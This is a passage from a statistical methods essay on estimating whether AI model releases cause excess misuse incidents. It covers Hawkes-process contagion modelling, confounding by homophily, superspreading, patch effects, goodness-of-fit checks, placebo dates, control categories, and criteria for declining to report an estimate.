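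Adding the dates of the forum posts as a third series removes this error, and A's estimated effect on B falls to zero. More data on A and B alone wouldn't remove it. The analyst may have exact dates for incidents but only daily totals for the forum. *Modeling the Online Spread of Ideas in a Finite Attention Environment* (Calderon, 2024) develops a multivariate Hawkes model for this kind of mixed data and uses it to predict the popularity of YouTube videos.

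Adding the forum to the model can also hide real copying. If people in A post about their incidents and people in B copy those posts, A does cause incidents in B, but a model that includes the posts will attribute the whole effect to them. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the posts came before or after the incidents in A.

Diouane and Silver's study shows that such links can be fragile even between two clearly defined groups. They divided 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 into 128 in which the attacker died at the scene and 72 in which he survived. In the strongest link, each shooting that the attacker survived triggered an estimated 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died, after an average of 20 days. Diouane and Silver suggest that trials and investigations keep surviving attackers in the news for longer.

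But the same link was only 0.10 before 2000, with an average delay of 2.3 days, and 0.25 afterward, with an average delay of 4.4 days. The whole period gives a stronger and much slower effect than either part. A changing background rate would produce this pattern, but the model assumes a constant rate. The prior also allowed only values between 0 and 1, so the intervals could never include zero or negative values. A lower limit slightly above zero therefore isn't evidence of an effect.

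### People who are alike

An analyst with data on users' connections, such as a platform's contact lists, can check whether misuse spreads along them. But people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that homophily can make independent behavior look like copying.

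Their argument concerns two friends and an unmeasured trait, such as a taste for risk. One friend's past behavior is evidence about that friend's trait and, because the two are friends, about the other's trait too. The second friend's trait affects what that friend does next, so the first friend's past behavior predicts the second's future behavior even if neither influences the other. Controlling for the second friend's own past doesn't solve the problem, because past behavior reveals the trait only imperfectly.

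The effect can be large. Suppose 10 percent of users are inclined to misuse an AI system and do so in 10 percent of months, while everyone else does so in 0.1 percent of months. Suppose also that 60 percent of an inclined user's friends are inclined, compared with about 4 percent of anyone else's. If a user misuses the system this month, a given friend has a 5.6 percent chance of doing so next month, compared with 1.0 percent if the user doesn't. Misuse by one friend seems to make misuse by the other more than five times as likely, but banning the first would have no effect on the second.

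In this example, the friend's risk is just as high a year later. A kernel that fades within days is therefore evidence against the simplest form of homophily. But it doesn't rule out an interest that two friends share for only a week, and Shalizi and Thomas note that their result also holds when traits change. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share surroundings as well as traits; for example, two members of one chat group may hear of a new model on the same day.

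One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who never influenced one another. In about 77 percent of the networks, the estimated effect was stronger from the named friend to the person who named them, when an unbiased test would give 50 percent. The bias arose because people preferred to name friends with typical traits, so those who were named differed systematically from those who named them.

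The reverse mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people copied their friends' choices at random, and the trait had no effect on what they chose. Since friends tended to share the trait, each type of person came to favor one choice for a while, though that preference could later reverse. An analyst of misuse might conclude that a certain kind of user is drawn to a certain scam when those users were only copying one another.

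Several kinds of extra data could separate similarity from influence:

- **Traits:** It is enough to measure every trait that affects the behavior, or every trait that affects who connects with whom. This is a lot to ask. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics and still couldn't exclude an unmeasured one.
- **A comparison contact:** Some contacts are just as similar to a person but couldn't have influenced them. If a real contact's behavior predicts the person's behavior better than theirs does, the difference is probably influence.
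- **Experiments:** If chance decides who sees a post, the people who see it don't differ systematically from those who don't.

Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting everyone into two random halves and testing whether the past behavior of one half predicts the behavior of the other. On average, it should only if people influence each other. They warn that the test may have little power. It also assumes that no outside event affects both halves, so it would fail after a model release.

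For AI misuse, the most useful data would probably be a log of who opened a shared prompt and when. AI companies and platforms may have such logs, but public incident databases don't. Researchers would still need to compare the people in the log with similar people who didn't see the prompt, because those who open it may already be inclined to use it.

### Some incidents inspire many copies and most inspire none

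Online discussions provide a good test of whether all events are equally contagious, because each reply is linked to the post or comment that triggered it. Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, studied 38,616 discussions from six weeks in 2019 on r/ireland, a Reddit forum. The average post or comment received 0.67 replies, but a few received many, and an estimated 58 to 62 percent of posts received none. Posts submitted between 4 a.m. and noon also led to larger discussions, with about 4 entries on average, compared with about 2.5 for posts between 3 p.m. and 2 a.m.

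Meagher and Friel borrowed a model from research on superspreading, in which a few patients cause most infections. Each post has its own expected number of replies, and the variance of the actual number is

n + n²/ψ

A small ψ means contagiousness is very unequal, while a very large ψ reproduces the standard model. Suppose a jailbreak directly causes 30 incidents and n is 0.4, as in the earlier example. The average total is still 50. But if ψ is 0.1, 85 percent of incidents inspire no copies, compared with 67 percent in the standard model. The standard deviation of the total also rises from 12 to 19. The usual intervals and bootstrap simulations leave out this extra variation, so they will be too narrow.

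The average itself is wrong if incidents that follow a release are unusually contagious. Suppose n is 0.4 over the whole record but 0.6 for incidents that use a famous jailbreak, including the copies. The 30 direct incidents then lead to a total of 75 instead of 50. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* provides some evidence that prominence matters this much. One contagion rate in its model tripled after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014.

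The analyst can let the kernel depend on the size of each incident's audience. *Predicting Tweet Posting Behavior on Citizen Security* (Pulido and Gómez, 2024) did this for posts about safety in Bogotá, making the effect of each post or repost proportional to the account's number of followers. The model reproduced the daily rhythm of posting but underestimated the peaks. An incident's severity may be a poor substitute for its audience size. In all four of Boyd and Molyneux's datasets, the shootings with the most victims triggered fewer further shootings than average, although the estimates were very uncertain.

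Differences in contagiousness can also make it hard to tell whether a burst is still growing. For the South Korean outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, Sornette had outside evidence on the typical delay between infections. Assuming a constant n, he estimated it at 1.77 from 135 cases, which would mean the outbreak was still growing. He then let n depend on when the infecting person fell ill.

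| Symptoms began | Estimated n | Minimum from contact tracing |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 (first patient) | 27.5 | 26 |
| May 17 to 27 | 3.87 | 2.49 |
| May 28 or later | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last estimate is below the documented minimum because the method attributed some late infections to the more contagious middle group. Both figures are far below 1, so the outbreak was already ending. The exact date of the change is less certain, and assuming a longer delay moves it to May 25.

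Even the separate averages hide large differences between people. Five people caused 83 percent of the documented infections, and three of them, who caused 38, 21 and 4 infections, belonged to the middle group. Sornette checked whether chance could explain that group's high average. If the group's true n had been 1 or less, the probability of so many infections would have been at most 0.2 percent, even with extremely unequal contagiousness.

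New cases kept rising until June 1, after n had fallen sharply, because earlier infections were still producing symptoms. A standard measure based on when the newly infected fell ill didn't drop below 1 until June 13. AI misuse could follow the same pattern over a shorter period. Incidents may keep increasing after people have stopped copying the latest ones, so a rising count doesn't prove that a countermeasure failed.

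### Running out of people

Suppose a jailbreak appeals to only 200 people, n is 1.5, and the delay between an incident and each of its copycats is exponentially distributed with a mean of two days. The standard model would predict that one incident leads to about 96 more in two weeks and 5,400 in 30 days.

The finite-population version, introduced in *SIR-Hawkes*, multiplies the whole intensity by the share of people who haven't acted yet:

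λ(t) = (1 − C(t)/N) × [μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)]

If each of N possible misusers can act only once, and C(t) of them have acted before time t, the effective branching ratio falls from n to n × (1 − C(t)/N). With n = 1.5 and N = 200, it reaches 1 when a third of them, about 67 people, have acted. After that, each incident triggers fewer than one further incident on average.

The burst doesn't stop there, because the incidents that have already happened continue to inspire others. If z is the share of people who eventually act, then, ignoring chance and the background,

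z = 1 − e^(−nz)

For n = 1.5, z is 0.58, or about 117 of the 200 people. If one incident started the burst, 116 of the 117 have a parent, so a standard fit to the complete burst would give an n of about 0.99. The analyst would conclude that contagion was just below the threshold for runaway growth, when it began well above the threshold and died out because the pool of remaining people shrank.

N is hard to estimate early in a burst. After 20 incidents, the effective n has fallen from 1.5 to 1.35 if N is 200, or to 1.47 if N is 1,000. No fit to 20 incidents can detect that difference, but the final totals would be about 117 and 583 incidents, respectively. The "diffusion" rating that CNAS proposes for jailbreaks could at least indicate the order of magnitude of N.

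The formula also fails if people misuse a system repeatedly, as many probably do. How long each person stays interested then matters more than how many people there are. The standard model also gives ten incidents on the same day ten times the effect of one, but readers who have seen the first story may ignore the other nine. Calderon's thesis includes a model in which opinions compete for a limited amount of attention, and the same idea would suit stories about misuse.

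### When a patch or ban changes the kernel

A patch can reduce copying as well as direct misuse. If the patch makes a method stop working, nobody can copy earlier incidents that used it, so the kernel's effect should decrease on the patch date for every incident, old or new. If a forum instead bans posts about new incidents, people who saved the old posts can still use them, so only incidents after the ban should have a smaller n.

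In the earlier example of a jailbreak with a total excess of 50, a patch on day 5 ended all direct misuse but left copying unchanged. The other two possibilities give lower totals:

| What happens to copying on day 5 | Total excess |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 35.7 |
| People stop copying new incidents but still copy old ones | 32.0 |
| All copying stops | 26.4 |

The analyst can't tell from a single burst which of these happened, because the totals differ by less than their chance variation. The analyst has to decide from what the patch or ban did. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching to verifying users' identities and cutting off public access. An identity check mainly reduces the number of people who can copy, so it lowers N in the finite-population model.

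To estimate the change in n, the analyst can fit one value before the known date and another after it. Sornette's method does this too, but it also searches for the date. In the MERS outbreak, the drop in n on May 28 coincided with faster diagnosis. The average time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation fell from 8.1 to 4.4 days, which left patients less time to infect others. This supports the idea that an intervention can change n abruptly. However, it took data up to June 11, about one typical infection delay after the change, to establish that n had fallen below 1.

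A moderate change in n is unlikely to be detectable in a small misuse record. Suppose there are 40 incidents before a patch and 40 after it, and each estimate of n has a standard error of 0.2, as in the earlier example. The standard error of the difference is then 0.28, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 could easily be chance. If n appears to fall, the patch may not be the reason, because n also falls when few people are left to join a burst or when readers lose interest. A group of users who had the same jailbreak but received the patch later would help separate these explanations, since only the patch should affect the two groups at different times.

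## Checking the fit and reporting the result

A model that makes several of these wrong assumptions can still produce a precise-looking estimate of excess incidents. Five checks can expose some of the errors. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which needs only the fitted model and the incident dates.

### Time rescaling

The integral of the fitted intensity between two incidents, called the rescaled gap, is the expected number of incidents in that gap under the model. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, however irregular the original dates are. In the earlier example, with a background of 2 per day and a kernel of 0.25e^(−0.5u), if the second recorded incident comes one day after the first, the rescaled gap is 2 + 0.5(1 − e^(−0.5)) = 2.2. A rescaled gap at least that large should occur about 11 percent of the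 time.

The average of the rescaled gaps is not a useful test. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit makes the expected number of incidents equal the actual number, so the average will be close to 1 even for a bad model.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead compares the whole distribution of rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution. It measures the largest difference, across all lengths x, between the share of gaps shorter than x and the predicted share, 1 − e^(−x). With 60 incidents, that difference has to exceed about 0.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The model can therefore still pass when 65 percent of the gaps are shorter than 0.69, although the exponential distribution predicts 50 percent.

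Too many very short rescaled gaps mean that the fitted intensity was too low during bursts, perhaps because a jailbreak is missing from the calendar. Too many long gaps mean that the model predicted copycat incidents that didn't happen. If the short gaps cluster in the same few months, the background rate is probably wrong, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can't detect this clustering because it ignores the order of the gaps.

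The analyst therefore also needs a test of independence, such as the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether each gap is correlated with earlier ones. Lallouache and Challet note that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to make the gaps look exponential but does not make them independent. They fitted a kernel made of four exponentials to currency trades, two days at a time. It passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (average p-value 0.06) and a test of whether the gaps varied too much (0.54), but failed the independence test (0.01).

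Coarse timestamps can make a good model fail a goodness-of-fit test. Lallouache and Challet used trades recorded in steps of a tenth of a second, and none of their fits passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test until they spread the trades randomly within each step. Misuse incidents recorded only by day also need to be spread randomly within each day.

### Why a wrong model can pass

The standard test assumes the analyst knew the intensity in advance. In practice, the analyst fits the model to the same incidents used to test it, so the fit looks better than it should. Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, measured this effect on simulated records of about 5,000 events. A test at the 5 percent level should have rejected the true model in about 25 of 500 records, but it rejected it in none.

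They also simulated clusters with a hidden common cause and no contagion. A Hawkes model with an exponential kernel passed the fit check in 434 of 500 records, and one with a power-law kernel passed in all 500. A good fit is therefore almost no evidence of contagion. Baars and colleagues developed a test that accounts for the model having been fitted to the same data, but it rejected the exponential model in only 44 of the 500 records. With ten times as many events, it rejected the model in 258.

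The correction can still matter in a small record. For 191 cases of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in Florida, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.48 for a self-exciting model, and the corrected test gave 0.048.

Testing the model on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because the p-value then tends to be too low, as *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) explains. The paper's remedy relies on resampling many records of the same process. Bonnet, Dion-Blanc and Sadeler Perrin (2024) point out in *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* that several records are not always available, and a misuse analyst usually has only one. The test by Baars and colleagues works on a single record but assumes a constant background rate.

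*On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes* (Kling and Vetter, 2024) proposes a bootstrap test that is probably the most practical choice for misuse. It follows the same steps as the parametric bootstrap for n but recalculates the test statistic for each refitted record. The real statistic should be unusual compared with the simulated ones only if the model is wrong. Kling and Vetter's proof that the method works in large samples covers only the case without contagion, but they report that it also works in practice for self-exciting processes.

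These problems affect the p-values for the cyberattack model, which come from the standard test. Boumezoued and colleagues rejected only the version with the shortest list of vulnerabilities. They tested each version on the attacks they had fitted it to, which makes the p-values too high, but their source gives only the date of each attack, which can make the p-values too low. In any case, the rejected version's p-value of 0.048 hardly differs from the 0.051 for the version with the next list.

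### Placebo dates

Suppose a database records 100 AI-assisted frauds in the 30 days after a release, and the model expects 60 without it. To find out how often an excess of 40 appears for no particular reason, the analyst repeats the whole calculation at dates without a release. If 9 of 200 placebo dates give an excess at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(9 + 1)/(200 + 1) = 10/201, or about 0.05

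The added 1 counts the real date among the possible dates, so the p-value can never be zero.

This p-value is less precise than it looks because the 200 placebo periods overlap heavily. A three-year record contains only about 36 separate 30-day periods, so a single large burst can account for several of the nine.

The placebo dates also have to resemble the release date. If frauds have grown from 20 a month to 60, most early months can't produce an excess of 40 by chance, and including them makes the real excess look rarer than it is. One solution is to use only months with a similar expected count. Another is to divide each excess by the square root of its expected count. The real excess of 40 then becomes 40/√60 = 5.2, and a month with 20 expected frauds would need an excess of only 23 to match it.

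Season also matters. If the release came in late November, when shopping fraud may rise anyway, the best comparison is late November in other years, but a three-year record contains only two other Novembers. The analyst can instead estimate the seasonal pattern from the whole record and include it in the expected count for every date. Matching the day of the week helps if reports drop on weekends.

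Placebo excesses should average about zero. If they average 15, the model underestimates ordinary growth, and the analyst should correct the background rate before interpreting the real excess. Enough placebo dates can be hard to find because AI companies release models so often. Using dates that follow only minor releases makes the test stricter, since some of those releases may have caused a little misuse.

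### Control categories

A low placebo p-value shows that something unusual happened after the release, but it could have been a change in reporting. Repeating the analysis on a harm that the release couldn't have affected (a control category) can reveal such a change and help correct for it.

Suppose the model expected 40 incidents in the control category and the database recorded 48, a rise of 20 percent. If reporting of frauds rose equally, the database would have recorded 72 frauds even if the release had caused none, so the excess falls from 40 to 28. But 48 is a small count, and the change in reporting could plausibly be anything from a 10 percent fall to a 59 percent rise. The corrected excess then ranges from about 5 to 46, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of frauds.

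A good control category involves the same kinds of victims as the misuse under study, and the same journalists and editors cover it. After the release of a voice-cloning tool, for example, the analyst might use frauds committed with AI-written text. Driverless-car accidents would be a poor choice, even though a voice-cloning tool can't affect them, because different reporters cover them and the number of reported accidents could stay flat while press interest in fraud doubled.

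The check can also mislead if offenders switch methods. If the new tool draws people away from text-based fraud, the count in the control category falls, and the correction makes the estimated excess too large. Using two or three control categories helps, because a change in reporting should affect them all, while switching probably affects only one.

### Forecasting against a simpler model

The next check is whether contagion helps predict later incidents. A suitable rival is negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than independent events would. For week w, it might give the expected count as

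m_w = E_w × e^(a + bw + cR_w)

where E_w is exposure, b is the weekly trend and R_w is 1 in the weeks after the release and 0 otherwise. The variance is m + m²/k, so a small k allows large swings from week to week. Setting R_w to zero gives the count expected without the release, and the difference is the excess. Nothing in the formula depends on earlier incidents.

The analyst fits the Hawkes model and the regression to the same early part of the record, then compares how much probability each assigned to the later weekly counts. Both should forecast the whole later period from the same starting date. If only the Hawkes model can update its forecast every week, it has an advantage whenever a surge lasts several weeks, whatever the cause. When the record contains only one release, the analyst can use the later data to test how quickly the effect faded, but not whether another release would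 have the same effect.

If the regression predicts as well as the Hawkes model, the analyst should prefer the regression, because it needs fewer assumptions to estimate the excess. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out copying. When most copycats act in the same week as the original incident, the regression treats the resulting clusters as extra weekly variation and may lose very little accuracy.

Yearly totals are an even weaker test. Boumezoued and colleagues used their fitted models to simulate a year 10,000 times and compared the totals with the 2,649 attacks recorded in 2022. They judged that the models captured the dynamics of the attacks. But a forecast that repeated the 2021 total of 2,528 would have missed by less than 5 percent.

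*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (January 2025) uses an even simpler method, comparing jailbreak prompts before and after a June 2023 update that made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak. It uses more than 1,400 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The comparison doesn't require any claim about who copied whom.

The comparison's main weakness is that only about six months of data precede the update. Suppose the monthly count had risen from 50 in January to 100 in June, then fallen to 60 and stayed there. A straight line predicts 810 prompts for the rest of the year, while steady percentage growth predicts about 1,000, so the update would have prevented either 450 or about 640 prompts. The comparison also has no control category, so it can't separate the update's effect from the effects of fading interest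 or a move to private forums. And it counts shared prompts, which may not rise and fall with misuse.

### Recovering known answers

The last check is to run the entire procedure on simulated records for which the analyst knows the right answer. They should be as long as the real record, with about as many incidents and the same imprecise dates. At least four cases are worth simulating:

| What happens after the simulated release | Correct excess | Error to look for |
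|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | An effect of the release |
| The release directly causes 24 incidents and n is 0.4 | 40 | Too wide or too narrow an interval |
| An outside surge adds 40 incidents and nobody copies them | 40, all direct | Contagion |
| Misuse stays the same but the reporting probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for 30 days | 0 | An excess of about 40 |

The reporting surge raises the count in those 30 days from an expected 60 recorded incidents to 100, as do the release and the outside surge. The analyst can't identify the reporting surge from the fraud record alone, and so should also simulate the control category with the same change in reporting. If the outside surge often produces a large estimate of n, the analyst shouldn't report a split between direct and triggered incidents.

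With 200 simulated records of each kind, a 95 percent interval should contain the correct excess in about 190. Counts from about 184 to 196 are within normal chance variation. If the interval contains the correct excess in only 150, the published interval would be much too narrow.

Simulating only from the fitted model would make this check too easy to pass. Some simulated records should break the model's assumptions, for example by having copycats wait a week or having a few incidents inspire most of the copies. The analyst can also vary the length of the record to see how much data the method needs. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a study of pain crises in sickle cell disease, includes a chart of how many data points it takes to tell a Hawkes process from a Poisson process.

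### A results table

The invented fraud release could lead to the following table. It assumes that the database recorded 30 percent of frauds before the release.

| Quantity, first 30 days | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded frauds | 100, compared with 60 expected without the release |
| Total excess in the record | 40 (95% interval 10 to 70) |
| Placebo dates | p-value about 0.05 |
| Control category | Up 20% (95% interval −10% to 59%) |
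| Excess in actual frauds, if reporting rose by 0 to 50% | 22 to 133, or −44 to 233 including chance variation |
| Rise in reporting that would explain the whole excess | 67% |
| Decay of the whole excess | Halves in 6 days (95% interval 3 to 15) |
| Direct and triggered incidents | No split: models with n = 0.1 and n = 0.6 predicted later weeks equally well |

The interval for the recorded excess alone would imply a p-value of about 0.01, which is stronger evidence than the placebo dates provide. The placebo result deserves more weight because real records contain surges that the fitted model doesn't reproduce. Recorded frauds probably rose because of something that happened around the release, but the data don't rule out that actual frauds stayed the same. This example, with 60 incidents a month, also has far more data than the deepfake series that Abraham and colleagues studied.

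### When to report no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining when the plausible range for a harm spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 5 incidents to more than 500, or when experts can't agree on a range. They designed this rule for total harm, which is always positive. An excess can be zero or negative, so the ratio between the ends of its range may be meaningless.

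One suggested rule of thumb is that a change over time should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. For the invented release, the excess in recorded frauds passes this test, at 40 plus or minus 30. The excess in actual frauds fails it. If reporting rose by 20 percent, the estimate is 78, plus or minus more than 100. The analyst can therefore give a single figure for recorded frauds but only a range for actual ones.

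Other problems are serious enough that the analyst shouldn't attribute any excess to the release:

- Most incidents have only a publication date or a date known to the month.
- Placebo excesses still average well above or below zero after the analyst has adjusted the background.
- The control category rose about as much as the misuse under study.
- The intervals miss the correct excess too often in the recovery simulations.
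- Another major release or event falls in the same period, which leaves at most a combined excess for the group.

The analyst should choose these conditions before calculating the excess, because it is tempting to relax them once there is an interesting number to publish. When one of them applies, the report should give the recorded counts, name the check that failed and state that the effect is unknown, because readers could easily mistake a missing estimate for a finding of no effect. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstention as "a valid finding in its own right", since readers learn that current evidence isn't enough to answer the question.
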